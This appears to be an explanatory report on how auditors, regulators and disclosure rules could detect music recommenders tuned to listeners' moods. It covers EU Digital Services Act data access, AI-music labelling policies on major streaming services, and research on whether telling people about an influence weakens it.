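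An auditor could also use experiment logs to learn what the company knew. If one version of a recommender increased listening but got lower satisfaction ratings, and the company released it anyway, that would show that the company considered listening more important than satisfaction, though it would not prove that the music harmed anyone. The auditor would need the rejected versions too, because a company that keeps only its successful tests can hide the choices it made.

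The main weakness of such an audit is that the company supplies the evidence. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some platforms would prefer researchers to submit hypotheses for the platforms to test themselves. It calls this model "independence by permission" and illustrates the risk with Meta's work with about two dozen prominent researchers during the 2020 US election. Meta did not reveal temporary changes it had made to its algorithms. According to a later independent study, this made its platforms look better at limiting misinformation in the research than they normally were. A music company could likewise run its most cautious recommender during an audit.

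### Which services must allow an audit?

The strongest legal powers of inspection come from the EU's Digital Services Act, but they apply only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, these services must assess systemic risks, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data, explain their algorithms to regulators and offer a recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. An auditor could compare that recommender with the personalised one.

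The list includes TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook, all of which play a lot of music. It still includes no dedicated music streaming service, even after the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026. Because Spotify isn't on the list, auditors of Spotify don't have these powers and have to rely on test accounts, volunteers, personal data requests under the GDPR and whatever the company agrees to share.

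Even on the listed platforms, current independent audits are unlikely to reveal emotional tuning. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that this year's reports don't establish whether companies keep their users safe. The reports compare each company's performance with the risks the Act describes. Across 12 services, the recurring topics were the protection of minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. An auditor can still disagree with the company it examines. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and Pornhub has again refused to introduce site-wide age verification.

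### Researchers' access to data in 2026

Article 40 of the Act lets approved researchers request data that a very large platform doesn't publish. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) puts this into practice. Its examples of data researchers can request cover almost everything an auditor of emotional tuning would want, including records of what each person saw and did, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. A platform can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, though those concerns may lead to stricter conditions on access.

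The request must concern a systemic risk in the EU. A researcher studying whether TikTok's choice of music prolongs low moods would probably have to present the effect as a risk to mental well-being. Researchers must also commit to publishing their results free of charge, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The regulator decides on requests for all the very large platforms established in Ireland, including TikTok.

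So far, the process has produced little data. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data about political content on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Their application failed on five of seven counts and was rejected in February 2026, after about 80 working days. Both researchers were full-time university employees, but they hadn't proved that they qualified for access because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They advise applicants to treat a request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data-protection officers from the start.

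By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests but none had obtained data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the Commission and national regulators met the platforms that month to help get the first requests started. In September there was still no approval, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarised in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Weller also described the platforms' catalogues of available data as superficial. Researchers therefore have to guess what records a company keeps before they can ask for them.

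Researchers can use a separate route for public data, but platforms disagree about what counts as public. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researcher access and gave it six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Public data could show which songs accompany popular videos, but an auditor would need private records to learn who heard them, in what order, and what gain the recommender had predicted.

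## What would listeners need to be told, and would telling them help?

To recognise emotional tuning, listeners would need to know what a music service is trying to increase and whether it uses guesses about their mood, but today's labels mostly show whether AI made a track. Experiments suggest that telling people about an influence often leaves them just as open to it. Disclosure would therefore help mainly by letting listeners opt out and by giving auditors a specific claim to test.

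A service could disclose four separate facts:

1. AI made the track.
2. The recommender uses an estimate of the listener's mood.
3. The system's objective is, for example, total listening time over the next two months.
4. The listener is part of an experiment.

None of these implies the others. A recommender that estimates moods could play only human recordings. On Suno, where users publish songs they have generated, an AI label would not explain why the service picked one song over another.

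### How services label AI music

Deezer began tagging fully AI-generated music in June 2025. Its software looks for traces that generators leave in the sound. People usually can't hear these traces, which differ between generators. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the software misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. If 90,000 tracks of each kind arrived in a day, roughly Deezer's peak, the software would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag up to 9 human ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag up to about 3,300 human tracks a year.

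Deezer sells this software to other companies and doesn't describe the test behind the error rates. The software may also do worse on generators it has no examples of, although Deezer reports progress with these. To reduce errors, the company tags whole albums, so a listener may not learn which songs on a mixed album are AI-made.

Deezer already excludes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations and editors' playlists. In October 2026 it announced a switch that will also let users remove AI tracks, albums and artists from their search results. The switch will be available worldwide before the end of the year, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

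Spotify's main label, the AI Persona badge, describes the artist's identity, not the recording. Spotify is applying it first to artists with audiences of a certain size. Listeners can tap the badge to see whether the artist disclosed the persona or Spotify's reviewers identified it. Artists can fill in AI Credits for the music itself, but Spotify relies on them to be honest.

By October Spotify had badged thousands of profiles, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). Spotify acknowledges in its statement that AI detection "has limitations" and will become harder as generators improve. So when it looks for spam, it combines AI detection with other evidence, such as upload patterns and listeners' feedback.

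Apple Music introduced optional AI tags in March 2026. In August it told labels and distributors that they must use the tags whenever AI created "a material portion" of a recording, composition, video or piece of artwork. Alston (2026) reports in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* that listeners were due to see a "Made With AI" label later in the year.

Anthony (2026), in *Apple's New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse*, criticised the original scheme because Apple took a missing tag to mean that no AI was involved. If nobody checks, a distributor who says nothing gets the same result as one who truthfully reports a human recording. Apple has since made the tags mandatory, which answers only part of this criticism. AppleInsider reports that Apple's vice-president Oliver Schusser told an interviewer the company has software that identifies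 AI music and the model behind it, so Apple could check the declarations.

Tidal has gone further and decided to remove all fully AI-generated tracks from 9 December 2026. MacRumors' *Tidal Bans AI Music, While Apple Music Sticks to Labels* (2026) puts the number at about 29 million, and Tidal expects to reject another 80,000 to 85,000 a day.

These policies can treat the same song very differently. Suppose a teacher generates a song with Suno and releases it under her own name and photograph:

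| Service | Likely treatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | AI tag, no recommendations | Traces in the sound |
| Spotify | No AI Persona badge, perhaps an AI credit | Artist's identity and voluntary declaration |
| Apple Music | "Made With AI" label | Distributor's declaration |
| Tidal | Removal | Ban on fully AI-generated tracks |

If a human pianist records under an invented name with an AI-generated portrait, Spotify might add a badge, while Deezer should find nothing to tag. The cheap mood music that Liz Pelly describes would probably get no AI label on any service, because human musicians recorded it.

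In July 2026 a group of music-industry organisations proposed a voluntary common standard with two labels, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted". To qualify as AI-assisted, a recording must be substantially the work of humans, who must also perform the lead vocals and main instruments. The standard would give listeners more consistent information about who made the music, but none about why a service played it.

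### How much AI music do people hear?

Uploads of AI-generated music have grown quickly. Deezer received about 10,000 AI tracks a day in January 2025 and more than 50,000 by that November, when they made up 34 per cent of uploads, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) puts the share at 44 per cent in April 2026, and it rose to more than half on peak days in June. Other services report similar shares. Schusser said in April that over a third of the tracks delivered to Apple Music were entirely AI-made, and Tidal flagged 43 per cent of the uploads it received over 90 days as AI-generated.

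AI music accounts for 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer and under 0.5 per cent of listening on Apple Music, much less than its share of uploads. This is partly because uploads include only new tracks, while people also listen to decades of older music. Deezer also keeps streams of AI tracks down by not recommending them.

Many of the streams aren't real listening either. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically to collect royalties. If the same share applies now, genuine plays of AI music make up about 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. In November 2025, AI music accounted for 0.5 per cent of streams and as many as 70 per cent of those were fraudulent, which leaves 0.15 per cent. The genuine share may therefore have tripled in less than a year or hardly changed.

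Even so, many people have AI music in their collections. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. The figure was 43 per cent in June, when Deezer launched a free tool for checking playlists on any major service. In the same survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no such music.

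These percentages come from different groups, and people who switch to Deezer may not be typical. If they were, at least 31 per cent of listeners would have AI music without realising it, because 74 and 57 add up to 31 more than 100. But a listener with one AI track in a playlist of thousands counts as having AI music, so the survey is better evidence of what people notice than of how much AI music they hear.

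In Deezer's 2025 survey of 9,000 people, 80 per cent said services should label AI music, and 72 per cent of streaming users said they wanted to know when a service recommends it. Listeners may need labels, since 97 per cent of respondents failed a test with two AI songs and one human song. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, a random guesser would pass one time in eight, so respondents did worse than chance, perhaps because they assumed most of the songs were human.

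### What EU law requires

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). But under a deal EU lawmakers reached in May, companies whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

The marking rule requires companies that provide AI generators, including those for audio, to mark the output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect it as artificial. A December 2025 draft of the voluntary code of practice on marking AI content recommends combining several methods, such as information attached to the file and a watermark in the sound itself, because no single method is reliable enough. But the marking rule doesn't oblige a streaming service to look for the mark or show it to anyone.

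Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires disclosure mainly for deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would seem authentic. A fake duet by two living singers would fit this definition, but a ballad by a singer who never existed might not. For clearly artistic works, it is enough to disclose AI's involvement in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. Most labels on streaming services therefore go beyond what the Act clearly requires.

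The Act also requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. This would cover a recommender that estimates moods only if it used biometric data, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from such data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, so brain signals from earphones, heart rate from a watch or the tone of a voice would probably qualify.

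A listening history probably would not count as biometric data, because it records what someone chose and not how their body behaves. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices support this reading, though one could argue that a habit of skipping songs is a behavioural characteristic. The guidelines treat the way a person types as biometric but not the content of what they write, and choosing a breakup playlist is more like content. Two apps could therefore both infer that a listener is sad, but only the one that used a heart-rate sensor would have to tell the listener under this rule.

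The Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring companies to disclose their objectives. Under Article 27, online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. A platform could respond by listing inputs such as listening history, location and popularity, which wouldn't tell a listener whether the system uses them to maximise satisfaction or listening time. A regulator might argue that the predicted chance of a listener finishing a track is one of the main criteria, but the article doesn't mention training objectives. It also applies only to online platforms, a category that may exclude services that stream only licensed recordings.

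Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a recommender that doesn't use profiling. This would rule out estimates of an individual's mood, but the recommender could still favour whichever songs keep the average person listening.

Data-protection law applies more widely. Companies must tell people why they process their personal data, and EU regulators' 2018 guidelines on transparency give "to offer personalised services" as an example of wording that is too vague. A service that estimates moods from listening histories should therefore say more than that it personalises music. But companies still have a lot of freedom over the wording, and none of these provisions specifically requires a service to tell customers that they are in an ordinary product test.

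### Does an AI label change how people respond to music?

Shank, Stefanik and colleagues (2023), in *AI composer bias*, asked people to rate music and say whether they thought an AI had composed it. People liked excerpts less if they attributed them to an AI. That could mean they attributed music to an AI because they disliked it, so the researchers also ran experiments in which they assigned the labels themselves. The label made no difference for electronic music, but people liked the same kind of classical excerpts less when they believed an AI had composed them.

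The label may have had no effect on electronic music because listeners already half expected that a machine had made it. If so, labels would matter most for music that sounds human, such as a solo piano or an intimate vocal. However, Fleckenstein and colleagues found that listeners' beliefs about who made the music had no effect. The two studies used different music and measures, and neither followed people through weeks of ordinary listening, so we don't know how much a small label on a phone screen would change what people feel or play.

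If labels do reduce liking, a human musician whose work is wrongly labeled as AI-generated could lose some listeners, especially if a service also stops recommending the music. Lower liking also doesn't necessarily protect listeners from manipulation, because someone may enjoy a song less because of its label and still become sadder as they listen.

### Does knowing about an influence weaken it?

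Experiments in other media suggest that telling people often doesn't help. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some people were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and others nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved.

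This tested disclosing the author, which is similar to labelling a track as AI-made. *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018), describes a test closer to disclosing an objective. The researchers invited people to contribute to climate protection and filled in a suggested amount in advance, which raised contributions. Telling people that the suggestion might influence them, what it was for, or both did not significantly weaken its effect. But people may have approved of the cause, and they might react differently to learning that a company wanted more of their time.

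With music, knowing the aim might even strengthen the effect. In *Trying to be happier really can work* (2013), Ferguson and Sheldon had people listen to upbeat music by Copland or less cheerful music by Stravinsky. Some tried to feel happier as they listened, while others just listened. Those who heard the upbeat music and tried to feel happier ended up in the best mood. In a second experiment, people who listened to positive music over two weeks of visits also became happier if they were trying to.

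An earlier experiment had the opposite result. Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003), in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating*, found that people who tried to feel happy during Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring* felt worse than people who only listened. The choice of music could explain the difference, since it is hard to cheer yourself up with the *Rite of Spring*. People who know they are supposed to feel happier may also report what they think the researchers want. Still, a notice such as "we chose these songs to lift your mood" could work as a suggestion or an advertisement as well as a warning.

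Knowing the cause of a mood may also help people keep it from affecting their other judgments. For *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*, Schwarz and Clore (1983) telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported less satisfaction on rainy days, but not if the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. They apparently allowed for the weather's effect on their mood when they judged their lives, though their mood did not improve. By the same reasoning, a listener who knew that a playlist was making them gloomy might feel just as gloomy but be less likely to conclude that their life was going badly.

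The weather study was small, and Lucas and Lawless later analyzed data from over a million Americans and found no reliable link between daily weather and life satisfaction. So the idea is worth testing with music, but the evidence is too weak to base policy on. A direct test would play everyone the same sad playlist, tell a random half why the service had chosen it, and then measure everyone's mood, how they rate their lives, and how long they kept listening.

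Disclosure could be useful even if it changed none of these measures, because people who object to a company profiting from their low mood could switch to another service or turn the feature off. To do that, they need an alternative, and they need the information at a point when they can act on it, rather than on page 30 of the terms of use.

### A specimen disclosure

An imaginary service that estimated moods, maximised long-term listening and was running a test could show this notice at the start of a playlist:

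> We estimate your mood from what you play and skip, and choose songs to increase the time you spend listening over the next two months. Until 14 March, half of our listeners, chosen at random, are getting sadder songs in the evening to see whether they listen longer. You can turn off mood estimates and leave the test here without losing any playlists.

The notice has no AI label because its facts would be the same if humans had made every song. It also leaves out phrases such as "to improve your experience", which could describe almost any objective.

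An auditor with access to the company's records could check most of what listeners are told against what the system does. The model's inputs would show whether it used only plays and skips or also the time of day and data from a watch. The reward formula would show whether "time you spend listening" was the real objective and whether the system counted listening two months ahead. The experiment log would show the dates, the share of listeners in each group and what the company was measuring. An auditor without access to the records could compare pairs of test accounts to see whether turning off mood estimates changed the music.

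The wording about mood is the easiest to evade, because a recommender can learn to prolong low moods without estimating them. The notice should therefore include the recommender's objective, whether or not the system estimates mood. If the company's own tests found that the recommender made people sadder, the notice should also include that finding, which an auditor could check against the test results.

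The sentence about the experiment could affect the results, because people who know they may be getting sadder songs might skip them or rate their mood differently. The company could instead say beforehand that it was testing song choices that might affect people's mood, ask for consent, and explain the details afterwards. An auditor could then check that the company had sent the explanation to everyone in the test, and that people who refused had received the ordinary playlist.
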